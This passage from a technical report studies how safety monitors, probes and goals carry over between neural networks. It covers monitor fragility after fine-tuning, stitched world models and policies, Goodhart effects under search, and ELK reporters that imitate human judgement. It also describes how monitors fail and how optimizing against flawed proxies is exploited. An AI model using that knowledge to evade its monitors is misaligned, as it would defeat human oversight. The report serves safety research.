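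| Requests a model should refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | −0.033 | 8% |

The high-stakes monitor's AUROC hardly changed, but its recall at a strict threshold fell by almost 12 percentage points. These recall figures are rough because no test set had more than about 150 negative examples, so a 1% false-positive rate amounts to only one or two false alarms. Still, they agree in direction with Bakker and Louizos's results.

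Small fine-tuning updates broke many of Duan's monitors, whereas Tsatsos's probes survived distillation on hundreds of thousands of examples. However, Duan's monitor for requests a model should refuse, trained on XSTest like Tsatsos's probes, was by far the most stable of the four. Tsatsos's result may therefore depend as much on what the probes detected as on distillation, and a probe for private information might have done worse on the same successors.

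Fine-tuning usually moved the information the monitor used rather than destroying it. In 42 cases that Duan checked, a probe retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. The frozen monitor worked almost as well when a map fitted on unlabelled prompts converted the new activations back to the old ones. In a test of 216 monitors, this method repaired all 111 that needed it.

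A monitor counted as repaired if it recovered half the lost AUROC or got back above 0.70. This criterion was lenient, and typical results were much better. Monitors for private information returned to an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted to shuffled pairs made the monitors worse, so the repair depended on matching each prompt with itself.

Anchored probes may need fewer repairs. Bakker and Louizos ran a smaller version of Duan's test on two Qwen models and found that anchored probes that combined several layers held up better than ordinary probes after both fine-tuning and quantization.

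Duan also trained a predictor to estimate the damage before running the monitor on the updated model. Its inputs included the kind of update, the monitor, the layer and the geometry of the original activations. For kinds of update absent from its training data, its ranking of monitors had an average correlation of 0.72 with the actual damage, compared with 0.58 for the best simple table of averages. For a model absent from its training data, it was barely better than the table (0.67 against 0.64).

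### What each method needs

All these methods use labels from the old model, but they need different things from the new one.

| Method | What it needs from the new model | Warning signs before testing with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old monitor unchanged | Training that started from the old model's weights | Fine-tuning, especially for fragile monitors |
| Fit a map | Unlabelled text run through both models, including examples of what the monitor detects | Carried scores that disagree with the old monitor's on fresh text |
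| Train on angles to anchors | One pass over a few hundred anchors | Inputs far from every anchor, or a model that does badly at the task |
| Train a new monitor | Labelled examples | None needed, because the labels can test it directly |

The first option takes the least work but gives no way to correct a shift. A fitted map works with an existing monitor, but someone must still be able to run the old model. The anchored method doesn't need the old model once the monitor has been trained, which helps if the developer has retired that model, but the monitor must have been trained on anchored coordinates.

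The warning signs detect missing data better than they detect differences between models. Choosing the source probe by its performance on other models did not prevent the maths failure on GPT-OSS, and the in-span fraction did not flag the jailbreaking monitor on Mistral. Even a good map is not enough when the property depends on the model, such as which questions a model can answer in Sadeghi and Becker's experiment.

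A small labelled test would catch failures this large. With 50 positive and 50 negative examples, the AUROC of a monitor near chance has a standard error of about 0.06, which is small enough to tell 0.52 from 0.78. Checking a strict threshold takes many more negative examples, because at a false-positive rate of 1%, even 1,000 harmless requests would produce only about ten false alarms. However, harmless requests are much easier to collect than attacks.

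## Stitching world models and policies

A stitched classifier handles each input separately. When a network plans or acts, its output at one step affects its input at the next, so small errors in a stitching layer can build up. Suppose stitching adds an error of at most ε at each step, and the network multiplies any existing error by at most L. After H steps, the error is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{H-1}).$$

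For five steps, this is about 2ε if L = 0.5 and 13ε if L = 1.5. An agent that sees the real situation at every step can correct some of its mistakes, but it can't undo a crash. The usual measure of success is also stricter, since it only counts whether the agent reaches the goal.

### Planning towards a goal image

A world model is a network that predicts the results of actions. In *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a frozen vision encoder turns each camera image into a set of numbers called a latent. A trained predictor then computes the next latent from the recent latents and actions.

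The user specifies a goal with an image of the desired outcome. The same encoder turns this image into a latent z_g, and a planner looks for the actions that minimize

$$\lVert \hat z_T - z_g\rVert^2,$$

where ẑ_T is the predicted latent after the last action. The planner samples action sequences at random, keeps those with the lowest cost, samples new ones near them and repeats. It carries out the first few actions of the best plan, takes a new image and plans again. The distance to z_g is a specification in this report's sense, because it ranks outcomes by one encoder's features.

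### Joining two predictors

In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning to predict the same environment makes predictors more alike, as the Platonic hypothesis would suggest. They trained predictors of the same six-layer design on different frozen encoders, including DINOv2, SigLIP, MAE (which learned by filling in hidden parts of images) and a ResNet.

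Over ten passes through the data, the SigLIP and MAE predictors came to share more nearest neighbours with the DINOv2 predictor in most environments, while the ResNet predictor remained different. After one pass, the predictors usually overlapped less than their encoders did, so the overlap did not simply come from the encoders. Training for up to 50 passes did not steadily increase the overlap.

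They then stitched pairs of predictors together, using a small nonlinear network, the adapter, as the stitching layer. A second such network converts the final output back into latent features. The planning horizon is five steps, and each predicted latent becomes the next input. The table shows success rates in PointMaze, where the agent moves through a maze, and Wall, where it has to get through a door in a wall.

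| First three layers | Last three layers | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | DINOv2 (unstitched) | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| SigLIP | SigLIP (unstitched) | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| MAE | MAE (unstitched) | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| SigLIP | MAE | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 0.72 | 0.00 |

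The unstitched rates come from the study's results table, though the study's text gives 0.90 and 0.66 for MAE. All the rates are multiples of 0.02, which suggests 50 attempts each. With 50 attempts, a rate of 0.62 would have a standard error of about 0.07.

Most combinations still planned fairly well, but in Wall the two that started with MAE almost never succeeded. Li, Ma and colleagues attribute this mainly to MAE's weaker planning in Wall, since an adapter cannot supply information that MAE's layers lack. However, MAE's first three layers succeed 56% of the time with its own last three, so missing information is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

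In all of these tests, the stitching layer converted the activations used for prediction but not the goal, z_g, which a frozen encoder computed directly from the goal image. To test whether a goal is still usable after translation, one could encode the image with the source model only, map the resulting latent into the receiving model's features, and have the receiving model plan towards it.

### The retention score

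Li, Ma and colleagues summarize each stitch with a retention score, the stitched success rate divided by the product of the two unstitched rates:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{S_{\text{stitched}}}{S_A\,S_B}.$$

The product is never larger than the weaker model's success rate, so the retention score can overstate, but never understate, the share of that model's performance that the stitch keeps. If two models each succeed half the time and the stitched model succeeds a quarter of the time, the score is 0.25/0.25 = 1, even though the stitched model succeeds only half as often as either original.

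The difference is smaller for the real results in Wall:

| Stitch | Success rate | Divided by the product | Divided by the weaker model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 to SigLIP | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| SigLIP to DINOv2 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| DINOv2 to MAE | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| SigLIP to MAE | 0.50 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

For DINOv2 to SigLIP, for example, the product is 0.90 × 0.86 = 0.774. The problem is clearest in the last row, where the stitch did worse than MAE alone but has a retention score above 1. In PointMaze, the two calculations give the same result because every pair includes a model with a success rate of 1.00.

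### Controls for the planning results

The study tests each pair in both orders and, for DINOv2 to SigLIP, three positions for the cut. In Wall, success rose from 0.30 with one DINOv2 layer to 0.38 with two and 0.62 with three. Li, Ma and colleagues infer that the transferable structure is concentrated in the early and middle layers. But moving the cut later also leaves fewer SigLIP layers to process converted activations, which could explain the improvement on its own.

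They report no self-stitching control. If MAE stitched to itself also failed in Wall, the adapters or their training would be the cause. They also report no test with the last layers untrained or removed, so three DINOv2 layers and two trained adapters might be able to predict the next latent with little help from SigLIP.

They also don't report repeated training runs, although results varied a lot between similar models. Three larger versions of DINOv2 succeeded only 72–74% of the time in PointMaze without stitching. They left ResNet out of the stitching test because its features didn't fit the predictors' format. ResNet's predictor was the least similar to the others, so the test can't show whether a large difference in geometry prevents stitching.

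A success rate also doesn't show why a planner failed. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two causes in unstitched world models. The method uses the planner's own formula to compute the cost of an action sequence known to work. If this cost is lower than that of every plan the planner tried, the planner didn't find a good plan. Otherwise, the model ranked a bad plan at least as highly as a good one.

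In Wall, 19 of 25 failures occurred because the planner did not find a good plan. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the known solution never had the lowest cost. Distance to the goal image separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 when Jia and colleagues computed it from the real final images, but only 0.54 when they used predicted ones. The goal image therefore specified the task well, but the predictions were not accurate enough for the planner to use it.

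In world models for another task, storing the weights with less precision changed the failures from the first kind to the second. Stitching also distorts predictions, so it may have a similar effect. Searching harder could then favour plans that the model scores too highly.

### New encoders for old policies

A policy chooses actions directly from what the agent observes. In *R3L*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) split policies into an encoder, which processes images, and a controller, which chooses actions. They trained the controllers on relative representations so that a controller from one agent could use another agent's encoder. Anchors are harder to use here because, as Maiorca notes, their activations change at every training step. The team slowed this drift by averaging each anchor's activation over time. They obtained matching anchors by replaying the same actions in both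 environments or recolouring the images.

*Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) presents SAPS, a later method that works with ordinary agents that have already been trained. SAPS fits an affine map between two encoders' activations for paired images. The table shows scores in a car-racing game for an encoder trained on red grass combined with controllers trained on green grass. The first column of scores is for ordinary agents trained and tested on green grass.

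| Controller's task | Ordinary agent | Stitched, no map | Stitched, R3L | Stitched, SAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 829 | 157 | 810 | 859 |
| Controls in a different order | 879 | 138 | 790 | 838 |
| No "do nothing" action | 889 | 252 | 817 | 853 |
| Slow driving | 996 | 83 | 476 | 824 |

Only the slow task changes the reward, by penalizing high speed and removing the usual cost of taking longer. It transferred worst under R3L, with a standard deviation of 430. Part of the loss came before stitching, since R3L agents trained on this task scored only 624 even with their own encoders. SAPS kept most of the ordinary score.

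A controller trained to drive slowly can therefore still do so with a new encoder. These experiments do not test whether a reward function defined on one encoder's features would also work on another's, because the game itself computes the reward.

SAPS performed worse in games that need more precision. In LunarLander, where the agent must land a spacecraft, ordinary agents scored 221 and 192 on two backgrounds under normal gravity, while SAPS agents averaged between 8 and 52. Yet in both the racing and landing games, the mapped activations had average cosine similarities above 0.9 with the receiving encoder's own. Ricciardi and colleagues suggest that small mismatches push the lander off course until it crashes, whereas a car can recover.

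In the video game Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, R3L agents scored 20 or 21 with their own encoders but averaged between −7 and 8 after stitching. The stitched agents' scores had standard deviations of 17 to 20, so some must have played well while others lost badly.

*Perception Stitching* (Jian, Lee et al., 2024) used relative representations to replace one of the two camera encoders in a simulated robot arm's policy with an encoder from another policy. Both policies had learned the same task from demonstrations, so only the perception changed. Averaged over seven kinds of camera change, the stitched policies succeeded 91% of the time at stacking cubes and 60% at opening doors. Without alignment, the rates were 7% and 4%.

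Without stitching, the first policy succeeded 27% of the time on both tasks, so stitching helped on average. But replacing an encoder can do more harm than the change it is meant to fix. When the only change was a black square over part of the image, the unchanged policy opened the door 95% of the time, compared with 59% for the stitched policy.

### A policy that wins without looking

High success rates can also mislead when a task has an easy shortcut. *Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) transferred policies between agents that play Go on a small board. It groups each agent's activations into 64 clusters, pairs the clusters across agents and reuses the source agent's response to each cluster. All the agents had the same goal of beating the program GnuGo.

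Transfer from an agent trained to imitate GnuGo to one trained by trial and error gave a win rate of 76%, compared with 39% in the opposite direction, although the similarity between the paired clusters was 0.045 in both cases. The low similarity is unsurprising because the agents were trained separately and the method compares clusters in each agent's own coordinates.

When a third agent was the source, the best one-to-one pairing won 69% of games. Random pairings won 48% on average, ranging from 0% to 96%. Another pairing rule matched all 64 source clusters to a single target cluster, which produced a policy that ignored the board and won 97%. A high win rate is therefore weak evidence here that matched clusters have the same meaning.

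### Updating a self-driving car's perception

*A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Li, Xiao et al., 2026) tests whether a driving policy can stay frozen when developers replace the perception module that feeds it. The stitching layer is either a linear map fitted by least squares to 2,048 pairs of activations or a 1×1 convolution trained so that the old perception decoder produces correct maps of the road from the new module's features.

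The table gives driving scores out of 100, which combine distance completed with penalties for collisions and other errors. The original system scored 98.6.

| New perception module | No repair | Policy retrained | Linear map | Convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different random seed | 34.9 | 99.1 | 96.0 | 98.5 |
| Different sensors | 15.3 | 97.6 | 43.8 | 91.2 |
| Trained on real roads instead of simulated ones | 34.8 | 35.1 | 35.6 | 89.9 |

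When the sensors changed, training the convolution took 0.91 hours, while retraining the policy took 22.18 hours. The linear map was enough for a new seed but not for the larger changes.

Li, Xiao and colleagues attribute the convolution's advantage to its greater expressiveness. But once trained, a 1×1 convolution is also an affine map at each position, even with the batch normalization they add. The two layers also convert different activations and were trained differently. The convolution learned from labelled maps of simulated roads, whereas the linear map was trained only to match activations. The labels may also explain how the convolution beat a fully retrained policy in the last row, since that policy apparently had to learn from driving alone.

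More accurate road maps did not always come with better driving scores. In the last case, the linear map produced more accurate road maps than it did after the change of sensors (0.390 against 0.313 on a standard measure of overlap), but the driving score was lower.

The policy kept its learned goals, and only the perception feeding it changed. All the driving tests used one scenario, a right turn at a junction without traffic lights followed by a merge into dense traffic. That is far too narrow to show that an updated car would drive safely, especially because the score does not show whether the policy still reacts correctly to rare hazards.

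### Learning a new goal on shared features

*RAIL* (2026) comes closer to transferring a goal. It first trains two agents, a teacher and a student with different observations, to represent situations similarly, then freezes their encoders. A new policy is trained on a second task using only the teacher's observations, then runs on the student's encoder. In one game, the second task rewards collecting a different class of object. The transferred policies did at least as well as students trained on the new task from scratch. The new policy therefore worked with features it had not been trained on, though only after the encoders had been trained to match.

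*BIFROST* (2026) defines the reward on latent features, using a network that predicts reward from the latent and the action. However, it uses the same encoder in the training and deployment environments, so it does not map between separately trained networks. The predicted reward also guides learning only in the training environment. In the deployment environment, the agent follows the finished policy, so its success there does not show that the reward predictor would still rank situations correctly.

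## When an accurate map loses what a goal depends on

A map can fit very well on average and still carry a goal badly. The argument goes as follows:

1. Researchers fit a map to minimize its average error on ordinary inputs.
2. A goal may depend on a difference that is rare, or that accounts for very little of the variance in the activations.
3. The average error can therefore be tiny even if the map removes that difference.
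4. A planner uses the goal to search for high scores, so it tends to find the options that the carried goal overrates.

Attackers create a similar problem for monitors when they search for harmful inputs with low scores.

### A small share of the variance

Suppose a source network's activations have a total variance of 1,000, and one direction has the value +1 if a patient has agreed to an operation and −1 if not. If the two cases are equally common, this direction has a variance of 1, or 0.1% of the total. A map that always outputs 0 for this direction and reproduces everything else perfectly has an R² of 0.999, but a goal that depends only on consent gives every situation the same score when applied to the map's output.

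Rare differences are even easier to miss. A feature that is 10 on one input in 100,000 and 0 on the rest has a variance of about 0.001. Losing it would lower R² by about one millionth.

Ordinary least squares fits each output separately, so it doesn't fit a small feature that the goal depends on less accurately in order to fit larger ones better. The map can still lose the feature if the receiving network doesn't represent it in a form the map can use, if the map has a narrow bottleneck, or if the fit penalizes large weights. With a ridge penalty of 1 per example, a map keeps 99% of a signal that the receiving network stores along a direction with variance 100, but only 9% of one stored along a direction with variance 0.1.

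Trained networks store some features much more weakly than others. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network that learned to output two properties of its input, an easy linear one and a hard nonlinear one. The network was perfectly accurate on both for new inputs, but the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in its last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%. A map could lose the hard property completely and still have an R² of about 0.95.

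The gap arose partly because the network learned the easy property first, and it narrowed when training started with the hard one. The other cause is that networks can compute a nonlinear property in several ways that no linear map connects. For example, XOR is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Network A could compute it with one neuron for "only the first input is 1" and another for "only the second input is 1", then add their outputs. Network B could use one neuron for "at least one input is 1" and another for "both inputs are 1", then subtract the second output from the first.

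| Inputs | Activation in A | Activation in B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 |

A goal that favours "only the first input is on" can be expressed in A but not in B, because the second and third rows have the same activation in B. More data or a more powerful map would not help.

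Lampinen and colleagues also report that networks trained only on hard tasks could look less similar to one another than to networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which describes the original experiments, speculates that the same may be true of brains. If so, a model that explains most of the variance in brain activity may still miss the most complex signals.

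### Measuring error in the units of the specification

A better measure compares the scores that the original and carried specifications give to the same inputs. For a linear specification with weights w, let Σ be the covariance of the source activations and let E be the average of eeᵀ, where e is the map's error on an input. The share of the score's variance that survives is

$$R^2_{\text{score}} = 1-\frac{w^\top E\,w}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}.$$

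In the consent example, both quadratic forms equal 1, so the score's R² is 0 while the activations' R² is 0.999. The opposite can also happen, as when Sadeghi and Becker's probes transferred well through maps with an R² below 0.5. For a nonlinear specification, researchers can calculate both scores for each input and compare them.

Researchers can also train the map to reduce this error, but then they have to know which distinctions the goal needs. Turning every molecule of a diamond into its mirror image would leave the diamond as good as before. A dog altered in the same way might look healthy but would starve, because it could not digest ordinary food. No one could tell from the geometry of the change that it matters for the dog but not for the diamond.

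### How search magnifies errors

Even a small error in the score is still an average over ordinary inputs. Suppose the true values of a set of options follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The carried goal scores each option as

$$U = V + X,$$

where V is the true value and X is an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3. Scores and true values then have a correlation of 0.96.

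Now suppose a planner picks the highest-scoring of a million options. The largest of a million draws from a normal distribution averages about 4.86 standard deviations above the mean. U has a standard deviation of √1.09, or about 1.044, so the winning score averages 5.08. Options with a score of u have an average true value of u/1.09, so the chosen option's true value averages about 4.66. The best available option averages 4.86, so the error reduces the value the planner gets by only about 4%.

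The result is very different if the error has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. If the error instead follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation of 0.3, the average squared error and the correlation don't change.

| Error, with the same standard deviation | Typical winning score | Average true value of the winner |
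|---|---|---|
| None | 4.86 | 4.86 |
| Normal | 5.08 | 4.66 |
| Student's t, three degrees of freedom | about 20 | about 0.2 |

With the heavy-tailed errors, the highest-scoring option is hardly better than one chosen at random. An error above 21 is about 86% as likely as one above 20, so a better true value adds little to an option's chance of getting the highest score. With normal errors, extreme values become rare so quickly that a very high score nearly always belongs to a good option.

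The amount of search matters too. With only 100 options, the largest heavy-tailed error would typically be about 0.9, while the best true value would be about 2.5. A test at that scale would probably show no sign of the failure that appears in a larger search.

### What has been proved about Goodhart's law

These examples are cases of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves when each outcome occurs as the selection threshold rises, for errors that are independent of the true value. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper bound, the average true value of the selected options grows without limit. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, that average falls back to the average across all options.

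Selection can do harm well before that limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and scored with an error that follows a power law. As selection becomes stricter, the average goal first rises and then falls back to where it started. Their rule of thumb is to keep at least a fraction √(ρ⁻² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation between score and goal. Even at a correlation of 0.99, this means keeping at least the top 14%. Selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is far stricter than necessary for the normal example above, where selecting one in a million worked well, but it is impossible to tell from the correlation alone which case applies.

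They also simulated recommendation algorithms with a measure that underestimated how addictive the recommended content was. The measure and the goal correlated at 0.8. Of 100,000 algorithms, the one that did best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the highest goal score was 56,539.

So far, most of these results assume that the error is independent of the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. If V and X are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, they show that

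$$\mathbb E[V\mid U>m]\;\sim\;\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

for large m, when a is greater than b. In the example with a million options, this means that the winner is worth at least about 4.64 on average, whatever the covariance. With heavy-tailed errors, dependence can be much worse. In their example, low-value options tend to have larger errors, and strict selection drives the true value to its minimum instead of back to the average.

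Light-tailed errors can still cause failure when their size depends on the option. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which options with true values between −1 and 1 get normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, while all others get exact scores. Strict selection then picks ordinary options with large positive errors over excellent ones. They say the true value of the selected options approaches 0 as selection gets stricter. It should approach 1, because selection still favours the better of the noisy options, but it does stay bounded, as they intended.

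Checking the average error separately for good and bad options does not solve the problem either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error has zero mean and the same variance at every value of the goal, but a heavier tail for worse options. This difference in the tails is enough to make the average value of the goal fall without limit.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, networks that score a language model's answers during training. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. Yet earlier experiments had found that optimizing too hard against small reward models makes answers worse. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to dependence between error and true value. A specification carried over by a map could have the same problem, because the map's errors are likely to be largest on unusual inputs.

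Limited search may still be useful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in its model, that a sufficiently capable agent does worse by maximizing a proxy than by not optimizing at all, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But for any amount of information, optimizing some proxy with that much information improves on the starting point if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can find in advance the point where optimizing a proxy becomes harmful, because nobody can write down the true goal and measure the tails of the error.

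That objection is weaker for a map between networks. Researchers can still use the original specification to score any input that the source network can process, so they can measure the error the map adds, but they cannot measure how far the original specification was from what people wanted.

### Translating a goal between models of the world

De Blanc's ontological crisis arises when an agent replaces its world model but its goal still refers to parts of the old one. *The Pointers Problem* describes a closely related difficulty for human values. People care about latent variables, the things in their own model of the world that they don't observe directly, rather than about raw data. Translating a goal into another model therefore means finding the corresponding function of that model's latent variables.

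This is easier if the two models receive the same inputs and can take the same actions. If one model learned from infrared pictures and the other from ordinary photographs, we first have to work out which parts of the world both models represent.

An early proposal in online discussions was to use the old model to generate many inputs that contain a concept, then see what becomes active in the new one. The objection was that this works only if the concept is easy to pick out in the new network. A network that predicted the world by simulating its physics in detail might have nothing that looked like "tree". A supporter replied that one could train a separate model to find the concept's boundary, using unlimited generated examples. But someone would have to choose that model's training objective, and an improvised one might not work in the next case. Exact agreement with the old concept would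 be enough, but no finite training run guarantees it, and which mistakes are acceptable depends on what the concept is for.

### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a translation is guaranteed to exist. They consider two models that make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each model has its own latent variable that fully explains the connection between the parts, so X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is known. The paper calls this condition mediation.

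The old model's latent, Λ, is natural if it also meets a redundancy condition, meaning that X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ on their own. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately natural, because any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine it, and the detailed states of two distant chunks are nearly independent once the temperature is known.

If Λ is natural, the new model's latent, Λ′, must determine it. The proof is short:

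1. Redundancy means that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.
2. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ′, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too.
3. These are the same variable, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant. So Λ has a single value for each value of Λ′.

The converse also holds. The new model could use X₁ itself as its latent, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁, and it could likewise use X₂. A guarantee that covers every possible new model therefore requires that X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ, which is the redundancy condition.

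The theorem gives a reason to expect that a goal about temperature, like the one in de Blanc's example, would still make sense after a change of physics, but no reason to expect this of a goal about the position of one molecule, which can't be inferred from the rest of the gas. Likewise, a secret that leaves a trace in only one place is not redundant, even though people may care about it a lot.

The guarantee also has an approximate form. If mediation fails by at most ε_m bits and redundancy by at most ε_r, then at most ε_m + 2ε_r bits of uncertainty about Λ remain once Λ′ is known. Wentworth and Lorell calculate this bound for a coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The side that comes up more often is nearly always the same in both batches, so ε_r is 0.058 bits and the bound is about 0.12 bits.

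However, this bound is an average, so like R² it can hide rare failures. Suppose Λ is a yes-or-no variable, and the new latent gives no information about it in one situation in 10,000. These cases add at most 0.0001 bits to the average remaining uncertainty, even if the goal depends on exactly those situations.

The theorem also shows only that a translation exists, not how to find it, and the function from Λ′ to Λ may be far too complicated for an affine map. Two trained networks never make exactly the same predictions, and some pairs of observations have no useful natural latent. The theorem is more helpful for choosing goals that are likely to transfer than for checking a particular map.

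### Maps that fit every case anyone checked

Work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) concerns maps between an AI's model of the world and a person's. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes learning such a map as the core difficulty. Suppose an AI guards a diamond, and a "reporter" is trained on the AI's activations to report whether the diamond is still there. People can supply correct answers only for cases they understand.

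*Prizes for ELK proposals* contrasts two possible reporters: a direct translator, which reports what the AI's own model represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from the camera footage. They agree as long as the footage is reliable. If a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the human simulator still answers that the diamond is there, even if the AI's model represents the theft.

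One suggested remedy is to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the AI's internal state. ARC's *ELK prize results* give a counterexample in which a reporter uses that state only as a source of randomness for choosing among the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers depend on the state without conveying what the state represents.

Maps between two networks can have this problem too. Suppose the photograph fools the old network but not the new one. A map fitted to reproduce the old network's activations should represent the diamond as present, while one that applied the old concept to the new network's better information should represent it as missing. Ordinary footage can't distinguish the two maps, and direct matching favors the one that reproduces the old mistake. Perfect agreement with the old network is therefore not always desirable when carrying a goal over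 to the new one.

Some evidence suggests that the worst case is not inevitable. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tests models that answer truthfully when "Alice" appears in the prompt but untruthfully on hard questions when "Bob" does. Linear probes trained only on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt still recovered much of the truth on hard questions with "Bob". The researchers had built in the untruthful behaviour, and each probe was trained and tested on the same model. The result therefore supports extrapolating from easy cases to hard ones, but it does not test doing so through a map between networks.

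### Tests for a carried goal

The failures described above suggest several tests, each of which a map with a high R² could fail:

- **Scores on fresh inputs.** Compare the original and carried scores, and look at the largest errors as well as the average.
- **Matched pairs.** Make pairs of inputs that differ only in something the goal depends on, such as whether the patient agreed. The carried score should change by the right amount and in the right direction, which a reporter that only used the internal state as a source of randomness would not achieve.
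- **Separated cues.** Include inputs where features that usually go together come apart. Without them, a map could rely on the wrong feature, as the stitched colour and digit networks did.
- **Known mistakes of the old network.** Use cases where people know the right answer and the source network gets it wrong. These show whether the map carries the concept or only the old verdict.
- **Increasing search.** Let a planner choose the best of 100, 10,000 and a million options by the carried goal, then score its choices with the original. In the example with normal errors, their true value would rise from 2.40 to 3.69 to 4.66. A fall at any point would show that search had begun to exploit the errors.
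- **Search for disagreement.** Look directly for inputs that the carried goal scores much higher than the original does.

Random testing cannot replace the last two. If 3,000 random inputs produce no serious error, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below one in 1,000. But a search through a million options could still encounter almost 1,000 of them, and it would favour the ones with the highest scores.

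As with stitching and monitors, the tests need two controls. One is a receiving network that differs from the source only in its random seed, and the other is a receiving network with random weights.

Testing a planner is harder when its options exist only as predicted latents, because the source network cannot process them. A developer then has to run the chosen plans, in a simulator if possible, and give the resulting images to both networks. The results apply only up to the amount of search tested. If the carried goal still works when the planner picks the best of 10,000 options, the developer could limit the planner to that number, but would have little basis for trusting it with a million.
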